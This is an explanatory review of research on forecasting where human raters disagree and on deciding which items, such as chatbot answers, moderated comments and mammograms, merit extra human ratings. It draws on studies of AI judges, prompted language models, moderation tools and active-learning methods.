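An AI judge can rate two answers as tied when neither is clearly better. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge a widely used prompt for comparing chatbot answers and counted how often it picked a winner.

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on the better answer and 73.8% of the pairs where they were divided. Where raters had significant preferences on both sides, the figure was 76.0%. It fell to 42.6% for pairs that people agreed were tied. The judge could therefore detect that two answers were about equally good, but it gave no sign that people would disagree about which was better.

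The HelpSteer2 results were less stark. The judge named a winner slightly less often when people were divided (57.3% of pairs) than when they agreed (64.6%), as it should. But this difference disappeared on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, where the judge named a winner 65.0% of the time.

The judge also favored certain kinds of answers on divided pairs. When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it preferred the one that suggested a solution 74% of the time. When a request was ambiguous, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification. A developer who trained a chatbot on these verdicts would be adopting the judge's preferences on contested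 policy questions without anyone having deliberately chosen them.

Developers can train a judge to state what share of people would prefer each answer. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to do this, using 50,000 votes for each. One used 5,000 pairs of answers with ten votes per pair and trained the judge to reproduce the observed shares. The other used 50,000 pairs with one vote per pair and rewarded the judge according to how close its forecast was to that vote.

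The second method works because its reward penalizes the squared error of each forecast. If the judge forecasts a probability p that a voter will prefer answer B, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the voter prefers B and p² when the voter prefers A. Suppose 60% of people prefer B. A judge that always forecasts 100% has an average penalty of 0.4 × 1² = 0.40. A forecast of 60% has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the lowest possible. The judge therefore gets the highest average reward by forecasting honestly, even though no pair has more than one vote.

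For the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the single-vote method reduced the mean squared error between the forecast and the observed share to 0.076, from 0.107 with the best prompting method. Training on ten votes per pair reduced it only to 0.097. This suggests that a company could spread its ratings over many items when training a judge, but it would still need several ratings on some items to check the forecasts.

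However, the votes came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. The experiment shows that a judge can learn to match a distribution of votes, but the variation among one model's personas may be quite different from the variation among people.

### Asking a language model to forecast the split

The simplest option is to ask an existing language model how people's ratings would split. Ni and colleagues tested this on hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2. They gave the models the guidelines human raters would have seen and told the models to consider how culture, context and ambiguous language might cause disagreement.

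A developer can get a forecast of how people will split by asking a model to state the proportion directly, for example "60% would say yes", or by asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. Stated proportions came closer to the observed split in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons, and were better at tracking which items divided people in 95%. This is probably because a model that recognizes the majority label may give it all ten times, even when the majority is narrow.

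The team also examined reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They compared DeepSeek-R1 series models with ordinary chat models built on the same base, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

For each of the five tasks, the researchers selected 200 items where between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority. On these, the reasoning models came closer to the observed split in only 9 of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. The chat models usually did better when told to think step by step, so reasoning itself did not seem to be the problem. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped.

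To look for an explanation, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different forecasts. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines, as if every rater would apply them the same way, while V3's considered people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage R1's approach.

On divided items, the share saying yes is always between a third and two thirds, so a constant forecast of 50% could never be off by more than 17 percentage points. The prompted models did worse, with an average error across sizes of at least 19 points for each task and type of model. A model that always forecast 50% would score very well on this test, but a router couldn't use it to tell contested items from the rest.

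Predicting which items divide people is the more relevant test. Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on thousands of items with several human ratings each. On hate speech, DeBERTa's predicted variance correlated at 0.55 with the observed variance, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. The small models also did better than the prompted models on all three emotion tasks.

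On chatbot answers, the task closest to AI oversight, they failed almost completely, with correlations of 0.02 or less. The best prompted model reached 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in disagreement. Adding five rated examples to the prompt moved the forecasts for these answers further from the raters' actual split in all 15 comparisons.

Larger models were somewhat better at forecasting disagreement overall, but size helped more with predicting the majority label. For negative emotions, forecasts of disagreement got worse as models grew. Newer and larger models may therefore still forecast disagreement poorly.

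The models in that study are now old, and the evidence on newer ones comes from different tests. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, and compared several models with their built-in reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning did not reliably improve the estimates and sometimes made them much worse. In their written reasoning, the models often stopped estimating how many people would object and instead judged whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, much as DeepSeek-R1 focused on the guidelines. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares the distributions of human and model judgments of emotion.

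### Five perspectives from one model

Another approach is to have one model judge an item from several points of view. Wawer and Chudziak had GPT-5.4-Nano vote on comments in five moderator roles, and the spread of the votes identified contested comments with an AUROC of 0.66. The model also gave its reasons in each role, and the researchers tested whether these contained information that the votes did not.

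They converted each set of reasons into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the five were on average. They counted the roles as agreeing if at least four of the five voted the same way. Together, these two measures sort comments into four states. The table shows how many of the 1,000 comments fell into each state and how much human raters disagreed on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

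| Votes | Reasons | Comments | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in the last state, where the roles mention the same considerations but reach different verdicts. They suggest this may indicate a conflict of values, since the roles seem to understand the comment the same way. One example was a complaint that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything. All the roles noted the degrading language and the political context. Those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the comment, and those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. Human disagreement about the comment was 0.82. The missing context could also explain the split, because nobody could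 tell who "these people" were.

Using the four states raised the AUROC to 0.72. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement reached 0.73. The method nearly matched it without training, though it used another 200 rated comments to set the similarity threshold for comparing two sets of reasons. Because 200 comments is a small training set, a classifier trained on thousands might outperform the method by more.

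Giving the five copies of the model different roles improved the results. When all five had the same prompt, the F1 score for finding contested comments fell from 0.59 to 0.50, slightly below the score for a simpler measure based only on how much the reasons differed. Asking the same question five times mostly reveals random variation in the model's answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3 had F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.58, close to the first model's 0.59.

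For the 41 comments in the second row, where the roles agreed on a verdict and gave similar reasons, mean human disagreement was 0.59, not far below the average of 0.66 for all 1,000 comments. Wawer and Chudziak had expected such cases to be candidates for automated decisions. The group is small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but five roles played by one model could quite possibly share a blind spot, and their agreement would then look like consensus.

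The roles disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, but the researchers counted only the most divisive quarter, about 250, as contested. If a router flagged every comment on which the roles disagreed, at least two thirds of its flags would be wrong. The states are more useful for ranking comments than for deciding which ones to flag.

### Do models and people split on the same texts?

Comparing different models may reveal more about human disagreement than giving one model different roles. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes recent research as finding that disagreement among model labels partly matches disagreement among people, to a degree that varies by model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is the broadest test. It took yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text involved negative campaigning or climate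 security, and selected 100 texts for each. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the texts using the same written rules as three human raters.

The models disagreed with each other more on texts where the three people were split than on texts where they were unanimous. In the seven studies where people agreed more overall, model disagreement, again measured as 2p(1−p), averaged 0.250 on split texts and 0.075 on unanimous ones. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.239 and 0.085. Both differences were statistically significant.

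A value of 0.25 is roughly what an 11-2 vote among the models would produce, while a 2-1 vote among three people gives 0.44. The models therefore disagreed on the same texts as people but apparently less, although three raters can split by chance on a text that nearly everyone else would label the same way. A router would need to treat even a couple of dissenting models as a sign that people may be split.

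The pattern also held in the other direction. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 online workers to label the ten texts in each study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The workers' disagreement was 0.14 higher on the texts where the models agreed least. This is closer to what a router needs, because the researchers chose texts by model disagreement and then measured human disagreement.

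Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions where three human raters agreed less. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that an AI judge matched the winning human label more often when more of the five raters had chosen it. The second result is less useful for routing. Judges make more apparent mistakes on contested items, but their answers may not show which items are contested.

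These findings are compatible with the failure of AI judges on MultiPref. One judge may pick a winner in every pair that divides people while another judge picks the other answer, so the disagreement shows only when their choices are compared. But this requires the judges to have different biases. If they all rate long answers higher, or all rate compliance above refusal, they will agree on pairs that divide people.

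The source of disagreement probably matters as well. In the political science studies, much of it came from unclear rules. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models agreed more with them too. Clearer rules could settle what counts as negative campaigning, but they can't resolve differences in taste, such as how long people like an answer to be. Disagreement among models is therefore probably a better guide to ambiguous instructions than to differences in taste.

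### Estimating a group's view

Amin and colleagues make the strongest case for using models to forecast human ratings. They used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 members of a group, such as women. A single model estimate of the percentage of the group who would call a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' ratings.

This is possible because one person's rating is a very noisy measure of a group's view. If a share p = 60% of a group would call a comment toxic, a single yes-or-no rating puts that share at either 100% or 0%, with a mean squared error of p(1−p), or 0.24. A model whose estimate is biased but consistent can easily have a smaller error. Averaging k ratings divides the error by k, so with enough ratings the average becomes more accurate than the model.

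For a yes-or-no question, a good estimate of the percentage who say yes also shows how split people are. On a graded scale, the average doesn't show this, because an average of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

Matching the accuracy of four averaged ratings is also a modest standard. For a comment that splits raters 60-40, the average of four ratings has a mean squared error of 0.06, or a typical error of about 24 percentage points. An error that size could change the forecast from 60-40 to 84-16. The predicted chance that two raters disagree would then fall from 48% to 27%, and the comment might not reach the top of the review queue.

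The estimates also varied so much between models that the choice of model determined whether the model or a human rater was more accurate. They got worse as groups became more specific, and were generally worse for smaller racial groups. Amin and colleagues found that people asked to estimate each group's view were better than most of the models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. A router relying on model estimates could therefore be least reliable where a small group objects to something the majority accepts.

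## Which cases gain most from another rater?

Even a router with perfect forecasts of disagreement would have to select which items get another rating. If a company wants each label to match the majority view, getting another rating for the most divided items is often a poor use of its raters.

### What a panel of three adds

Let p now be the share of raters who hold the majority view on an item, so that it runs from 0.5 to 1. One random rater gives the majority answer with probability p. A panel of three gives it if all three hold the majority view, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1−p). The total is

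p³ + 3p²(1−p) = 3p² − 2p³

Subtracting p gives the gain from using a panel, p(1−p)(2p−1). The gain is zero when everyone agrees (p = 1), because there are no mistakes to correct, and at an even split (p = 0.5), because there is no majority to find. It peaks in between, at p ≈ 0.79.

| Majority share | One rater matches | Panel of three matches | Gain in points | Chance a second rater differs from the first |
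|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 4.8 | 48% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 8.4 | 42% |
| 79% | 79% | 88.6% | 9.6 | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 7.2 | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

A 90-10 item gains 50% more than a 60-40 item, even though its raters disagree far less often. The last column, 2p(1−p), is useful to a company that wants to find which items divide people. It is highest at an even split, where a panel doesn't help match the majority.

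Larger panels are better at finding the majority view, but the improvement is slow when opinion is closely split. It takes about 40 raters to find the majority view nine times in ten on an item that splits people 60-40, while three raters do almost as well on an 80-20 item. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) concludes that when the budget for paid labeling is tight, it is better to set aside the few most ambiguous items and spend the money on easier ones.

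Adding a second rating without a third doesn't improve the chance of matching the majority. If each rater gives the majority answer with probability p and a coin flip settles ties, two raters give that answer with probability p² + p(1−p), which equals p. The whole gain comes from the third rater, who breaks the tie.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) simulated a router that kept requesting labels for the items with the most mixed votes. Each simulated labeler was right 60% of the time. The router did well at first but eventually fell behind a policy of giving every item the same number of labels, because it spent most of its labels on a small set of items. A tally of 600 to 400 still looks mixed, even though the majority is no longer in doubt. Three labelers will also all be wrong about 6% of the time, and the router never went back to items whose labels were unanimous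 but wrong.

This arithmetic assumes that raters vote independently. That is reasonable for people drawn at random who can't see each other's votes, but not for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, so the human majority was clear in most cases. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have matched that majority about 94% of the time. The real panel matched it 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

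The models often made the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so nine votes carry about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent votes. A company that wants the gains in the table should therefore get its extra ratings from people.

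### Why the first vote matters

The table shows what a panel adds when no one has rated the case yet. A router often already has one rating, which it can compare with the forecast.

Suppose 90% of raters would call an answer harmful and the model correctly forecasts this majority. The company accepts the first rating if it matches the forecast and calls in two more raters if it doesn't. Nine times in ten, the first rater says "harmful" and the company stops there. Otherwise, both of the others must say "harmful" to overturn the first rating, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81. The final label matches the majority with probability

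0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.981

A panel on every such answer would reach only 97.2%, because it also reopens cases that the first rater got right, where two dissenters occasionally outvote that rater. It would also require more ratings, an average of 1.18 extra per answer compared with 0.19.

This depends on the model forecasting the majority correctly. If it had forecast the wrong majority, the same rule would match the true majority 89.1% of the time, slightly less often than a single rater with no review. Routing on conflict beats using a panel for every case if the model identifies the majority more often than one random rater would. That means more than 90% of the time for a 90-10 item and more than 60% for a 60-40 item.

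A router can also give lower priority to conflicts on ambiguous items. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, did this to find wrong labels in collections of photographs and chest X-rays. Their score starts with how improbable the model considers the existing label, then subtracts how uncertain the model is about the item:

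−ln(probability of the existing label) − entropy of the model's prediction

Suppose the existing label is "not harmful". If the model gives "harmful" a 90% probability, the score is 2.30 − 0.33 = 1.97. If it gives "harmful" only 60%, the score is 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25. The label conflicts with the model's prediction in both cases, but the first is reviewed sooner because it is more likely to be a clear mistake.

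In simulations, a basic version of the method needed 33% to 40% as many new labels as random selection to get 90% of the labels right. The researchers also tried a score that favors items on which different versions of a model disagree, but it corrected significantly fewer labels, which fits the arithmetic above. On the X-rays, which had only two possible labels, subtracting the uncertainty made less difference. If a model has learned a consistent labeling error, however, its predictions won't conflict with the wrong labels, so those errors can go uncorrected.

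Checking for conflict again after the second rating may not help. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) tested this with a method for deciding when to buy another label. A second check improved results on a dataset of topics but made them worse when workers had to draw boxes around objects.

### Venire's simulations

Koshy and colleagues compared routing on conflict with routing on predicted disagreement when they built Venire. They trained its per-rater model on three quarters of the 107,620 toxicity comments that Gordon and colleagues had used for jury learning, and kept 15% for testing. The system puts a code for the rater in front of the comment and feeds both to a language model.

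The model predicted individual verdicts with 82% accuracy and the majority verdict with 87%. Always answering "not toxic" would have scored 79% on the majority verdict. Predicting splits was harder, with an AUROC of 0.69, which rose to 0.74 when the input identified the five people who had rated the comment. A company with a large, changing pool of raters would not have that information in advance.

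To simulate routing, the researchers picked one of each comment's five ratings at random as the initial decision. They then ranked the comments and sent a varying share of them to panels. One ranking used predicted disagreement. Another used the gap between the initial decision and the predicted share of raters who would call the comment toxic. If the predicted share is 85%, the gap is 0.85 when the initial decision is "not toxic" and 0.15 when it is "toxic".

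When the router used this gap, its decisions matched the five-rater majority about as often with just over 30% of comments sent to panels as with all of them sent. Routing on predicted disagreement barely improved the match.

The five stored ratings help explain why. If they split 3-2, a random rating matches the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three different raters from the five matches it 70% of the time. If they split 4-1, a single rating matches 80% of the time and a panel always does, because the one dissenter can't outvote the other two panel members. A panel gains 20 points on a 4-1 comment and only 10 on a 3-2 comment, but a router that looks for disagreement selects the 3-2 comments first. These gains are about twice those in the table, because the panel's members also helped define the majority. A panel of new raters would probably gain less from either kind of routing.

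Routing on conflict also uncovered more dissent than routing on predicted disagreement. This is consistent with the rule that dissent is most likely at an even split, because that rule applies before anyone has voted. Once a rater has taken the minority side of an item that splits raters 90-10, the next rater will contradict them 90% of the time, compared with 50% at an even split.

However, the simulation counted a disagreement whenever a panel had a dissenting vote, even if the first rating was unusual and the other two were ordinary. A company that wants to know which items divide its whole pool of raters would learn less from such a panel than from a 2-1 vote on an evenly split item, so routing on conflict is not necessarily the better way to find contested cases.

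### A harder test on a real forum rule

Koshy and colleagues then tested Venire on a task closer to real moderation. The Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue against their opinions, bans rudeness and hostility toward other users. The team paid 34 workers to apply this rule to comments from the forum. The model trained on 3,280 comments with one rating each, because real moderation logs rarely contain more than one rating per comment. The test used 200 comments with ten ratings each.

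The model performed worse, predicting the majority verdict with 77% accuracy and identifying contested comments with an AUROC of 0.63. Routing on conflict still beat random selection, but about 60% of the comments had to go to panels to match the consistency of universal review. The team did not establish how much of the decline came from having one rating per comment, fewer comments or a different task.

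People were no better than the model at predicting disagreement. The workers also forecast whether at least five of six other raters would agree on each comment, and earned ten cents for every correct forecast. Both they and the model were right 62% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that about 39% of the comments were contested, so forecasting consensus every time would have been right about 61% of the time. Matching the workers' accuracy is therefore a weak reason to use this model, although it does suggest that asking the first rater to guess which cases are contested wouldn't work much better.

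### What moderators did with the tool

The researchers interviewed eight volunteer moderators before building the final version. Five worried about the extra work and three about delays. One pointed out that if a decision takes three days, everyone may have stopped reading the post by then.

Six moderators from other forums then spent about 20 minutes using Venire as if they had just joined the ChangeMyView team. This time the model had been trained on the forum's real moderation decisions. The moderators could see its prediction of how each team member would vote, and they could start a panel whenever they wanted.

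All six started panels when they were unsure. Five considered doing so when the model's forecast contradicted their own decision, but only two when it predicted a split in the team. Most had settled on routing by conflict without having seen the simulations. Four also treated agreement with the model as a reason not to start a panel, and called it a "gut check".

Routing on conflict works because the first rating is independent evidence, but it isn't independent if the rater copies the forecast. One moderator said that when they were unsure and the model was confident, they would probably go along with the model. Their rating would then match the forecast, and no one else would review the case. Two others tried to decide before looking at the forecast. A company could enforce this by hiding the forecast until the rater has voted. Most of the six moderators felt that the model affected whether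 they started a panel rather than how they voted, but a short session with six people is too little evidence to tell whether they were right.

### When the majority is the wrong target

More votes make the result worse if most raters are mistaken. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains a dosing error that only 40% of raters notice. One rater catches it 40% of the time, but a majority vote of three catches it only 35.2% of the time. Sheng and colleagues also showed that a panel can do worse than its best member. If three raters are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, so it would be better to ask only the most reliable one. Chen, Lin and Zhou avoid this problem by assuming that the majority is always correct.

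For questions of value, the problem is often who the raters are. More ratings from the same pool bring a verdict closer to that pool's majority view, but don't make it more acceptable to a community that the pool represents badly, or to the targets of hate speech whom Fleisig, Abebe and Klein wanted to protect.

Even with the right pool, matching the majority can be a misleading measure of success. To estimate how well a classifier's labels suit individual people, *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) recommends scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the results, because scoring it against a panel's majority gives a biased estimate. If a classifier picks the majority label on an item that splits people 60-40, 60% of people will agree with it, but it would appear to be right almost every time when scored against the majority of a large enough panel.

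Contested items rank even lower for panel review if the aim is to give as many people as possible the label they would have chosen. On a 60-40 item, a panel raises the chance of a majority verdict by 4.8 points, but only 20 percentage points more people agree with that verdict than with the alternative. The expected share of people who agree with the outcome therefore rises by 4.8 × 0.2, or about 1 point. On a 90-10 item, it rises by 7.2 × 0.8, or about 5.8 points.

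A system designed to find the majority answer cheaply can also suppress dissent. *Minority Reports* (2025) proposes predicting which raters are likely to give a minority answer and canceling their assignments before they rate the item. This saves money if those answers are mistakes. But if a company wants to know how many people object to an answer, canceling those assignments would remove the raters most likely to object.

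### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, every mismatch with the majority has counted the same. Suppose instead that passing a harmful answer is nine times as bad for a company as blocking a harmless one. The table below shows three answers where the first rater disagreed with the majority. It assumes that the majority is right and that two more raters will vote.

| Majority view | First rating | Chance the panel corrects it | Cost of the mistake | Expected saving |
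|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% say harmful | Not harmful | 81% | 9 | 7.3 |
| 60% say harmful | Not harmful | 36% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 90% say not harmful | Harmful | 81% | 1 | 0.8 |

The contested answer is now worth four times as much review as the clear mistake in the last row. A router that ranked cases by predicted disagreement would put the contested answer first and treat the other two as equal, while one that prioritized only the clearest conflicts would put the contested answer last.

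Breast screening has costs this unequal, and later diagnoses show which decisions were wrong. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 45,602 women to test an AI system in place of the second of two human readers. Pairs of specialists reviewed the cases where the human and the AI disagreed. (One of the two screening centers also reviewed cases that both had flagged.)

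If a flag from either reader had been enough to recall a woman for more tests, the AI arrangement would have caught 65.4% of cancers and correctly cleared 88.2% of women without cancer. After the specialists' review, the figures were 49.2% and 96.8%. The share of cancers caught looks low because it includes cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which no human reader had seen at the original screening. By these figures, review prevented about 3,900 unnecessary recalls but missed about 117 cancers that a flag from either reader would have caught. That is about 33 unnecessary recalls prevented for each cancer missed, and whether it is an improvement depends on how the two harms are weighed.

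The specialists overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. They sometimes had good reason to doubt it, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was on record. But a panel that usually improves accuracy can also discard a correct warning, as happened here.

Routing cases by disagreement also shifted some of the work from initial reading to review. At the center that reviewed only disagreements, replacing a human reader with the AI halved the number of initial readings, but the number of cases needing review rose from 891 to 2,158. The researchers estimated that total reading time would still fall by 36% if each review took five times as long as an initial reading.

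When one kind of error is worse than the other, a router can send conflicts for review in only one direction. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a live trial in which two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled any disagreement. Senior readers then looked again only if the people had decided against a recall and the AI had recommended one. This extra review was meant to find more cancers, so it wasn't used when the people had decided on a recall and the AI had not recommended one.

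Another option is to rank cases by the risk of the most harmful mistake. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated several arrangements on 249,402 mammograms, each set to cut human reading by about half. Using the AI as the second reader lowered the share of cancers caught by 1.58 percentage points compared with two human readers. Using it to sort women into low- and high-risk groups raised that share by 1.33 points and reduced the number of disagreements that needed settling. For chatbot answers, the equivalent would be to send a possibly dangerous medical answer to another rater before an evenly split dispute about formatting, even if the model predicts that most raters will agree about the medical answer.

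## What does active learning show about where extra ratings pay?

A rating can improve the decision on one answer, and it can also help train a model that will evaluate thousands of others. Research on active learning focuses on the second use. A developer trains a model on a few labeled items, uses it to choose which items people should label next, and retrains it with the new labels added, repeating the cycle until the budget runs out. A company training a model to forecast rater disagreement could use this method to choose which chatbot answers to have rated.

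The usual rule, called uncertainty sampling, is to pick the items the model is least sure about. Developers often measure this with entropy. If a model gives "harmful" a probability p, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50-50. A 60-40 prediction has an entropy of 0.97, and a 90-10 prediction has 0.47. The same formula measures how split raters are when it is applied to the share who choose each label.

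Labeling the items a model is unsure of makes sense if each item has one true label and the person labeling it always gives that label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists these among the standard assumptions of active learning and argues that they often fail for language. The pet answer, for example, has no single true label. Suppose a model has correctly learned that raters split 60-40 on answers like it. The entropy of the model's prediction is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, so uncertainty sampling will keep choosing such answers even though further ratings would only confirm the split.

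### Uncertainty that more data can't remove

Uncertainty is reducible if it comes from a shortage of data, because more ratings will shrink it. It is irreducible if it comes from a real split among raters, because more ratings will only measure the split more precisely. (The technical terms are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.)

One way to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty is to train several versions of a model and compare their predictions. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the irreducible part, and the difference between the two is the reducible part.

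Suppose every version predicts a 60-40 split on the pet answer. The total entropy, which is the entropy of the average prediction, is 0.97. The average of the versions' own entropies is also 0.97, so none of the total is reducible. On an answer about mixing two medicines, half the versions predict that 95% of raters will say "harmful" and the other half predict 25%. The average prediction is again 60%, so the total is still 0.97, but the versions' own entropies are 0.29 and 0.81, which average 0.55. The remaining 0.42 is reducible because ratings of the medicine answer would show which versions are right.

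*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) supports this approach, with good results from picking items on which plausible versions of a model disagreed about the most likely label. The approach looks less reliable on subjective text. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) estimated irreducible uncertainty for 23 emotions and found that it tended to be higher for emotions that divided raters more, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 on test data. Despite this correlation, performance collapsed when the same model chose texts to label using a rule that favors reducible uncertainty, while it stayed stable with random selection or total entropy.

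### Comparing the model's uncertainty with the raters'

*Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, 2023) proposes a different rule, Disagreement Aware Active Learning (DAAL). DAAL trains a model to predict the full distribution of ratings and looks for items where the model's entropy is furthest from the raters' entropy.

The raters' entropy is unknown until they have rated the item, so DAAL has to forecast it. The developer starts with a random set of perhaps 100 items, collects several ratings of each, and calculates the entropy of those ratings. One language model learns to predict this entropy from an item's text. Another, the task model, learns to predict the ratings themselves. Each round then picks the item with the largest value of

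|entropy of the task model's prediction − predicted entropy of the raters|

and collects one more rating of it. The same item can come up again later. To save computing time, the team retrained the task model after every ten ratings.

Suppose the choice is between these two answers:

| Answer | Task model's prediction | Its entropy | Expected split among raters | Its entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
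| Pet discipline | 50-50 | 1.00 | 60-40 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Medicine dose | 80-20 | 0.72 | 97-3 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Uncertainty sampling and a router looking for contested cases would both pick the pet answer. DAAL picks the dosing answer because raters barely disagree about it and the task model's prediction is too uncertain. DAAL can also pick contested items. If the task model had predicted a 97-3 split on the pet answer, the gap there would be 0.78, and DAAL would pick that answer to correct the model's overconfidence.

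The rule can miss large errors because entropy doesn't depend on which label gets which share of the ratings. If the model predicts that 80% of raters will say "harmful" when only 20% would, the predicted and actual entropies are equal, so DAAL doesn't detect the error.

Like other disagreement scores, entropy comes out too low when an item has few ratings. If raters split 60-40 on an item, three ratings give an average entropy of only 0.66, so DAAL may measure a gap where there is nothing to learn. In the team's tests, about five ratings per item were enough to predict entropy well.

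Baumler and colleagues tested DAAL on two collections of online comments, each rated on five-point scales. One had 17,282 social media comments with about three ratings each on whether they were respectful, dehumanizing or supportive of genocide. The other had 20,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions with ten ratings each for toxicity, and the team also tested a version limited to five ratings per comment. When a method selected a comment for rating, the researchers drew one of its existing ratings instead of collecting a new one.

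On the dehumanizing question, where raters disagreed most, uncertainty sampling did clearly worse than choosing comments at random. The results for the genocide question, where they disagreed least, are unclear, because uncertainty sampling is ahead in the paper's main text but behind in its appendix. In a more direct test, on the question about respect, the team collected all of a comment's ratings at once. Random selection did better on the full data, but uncertainty sampling did better on comments whose raters all agreed. This suggests that disagreement itself causes uncertainty sampling to fail.

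The next table compares DAAL with the better of these two simpler methods on each question. The last column is the number of ratings the simpler method needed to predict the distribution of ratings as well as DAAL did, divided by the number DAAL needed.

| Question | Chance two raters differ | Ratings needed, relative to DAAL |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanizing | 69% | 1.80 |
| Toxicity, ten ratings | 52% | 0.97 |
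| Toxicity, five ratings | 52% | 0.90 |
| Respect | 52% | 1.25 |
| Genocide | 37% | More than 1.25 |

Baumler and colleagues report an average saving of at least 24% fewer ratings. The ratios in the table average 1.23, so the 24% seems to describe how many more ratings the simpler methods needed, which is a saving of about 19%. The saving also varies a lot. On the dehumanizing question, DAAL needed 566 ratings and random selection needed 1,022, but on toxicity DAAL was slightly worse than uncertainty sampling. About 300 of those 566 ratings were for the random starting set, so DAAL chose fewer than half of them.

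DAAL's selections changed as the task model improved. On toxicity, it first chose mostly comments on which it predicted raters would agree, and one rating of each was usually enough. Later it chose comments on which it predicted disagreement and the task model was overconfident, and about two thirds of its requests were for comments that already had a rating. Extra ratings of contested items were therefore useful mainly after the model had learned the easy ones.

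### Choosing who rates

A split among raters is irreducible only for a model that doesn't have the raters' identities. If two of five raters always object to punishing pets and the other three never do, a model that has their identities can predict every rating, so it matters who provides the next one.

In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) gave each rater a separate output layer, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had done, and used the model to select both the posts to label and the raters to label them. They used the same Gab posts and 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labeled by all six raters. The per-rater model predicted the majority label about as well as the best ordinary classifier, and its uncertainty matched human disagreement much more closely.

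Wang and Plank report savings of up to 70% of the ratings, because performance leveled off after the model had used about 30% of them. In one example, the F1 score for the majority label was 52.3 by then, or 94% of the 55.8 it reached with every rating. Most of the saving seems to come from later ratings adding little, however they are selected. On the Gab posts, the model predicted the majority label about equally well under all five selection rules they tried, including random selection. On the Brexit tweets, random selection gave slightly better estimates of disagreement than the rule they recommend, which picks posts where the raters' combined predictions have the highest entropy.

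Wang and Plank's method also requires the same identifiable raters to stay available long enough for the model to learn their habits. They leave open whether the model's uncertainty would match disagreement in a different group of raters.

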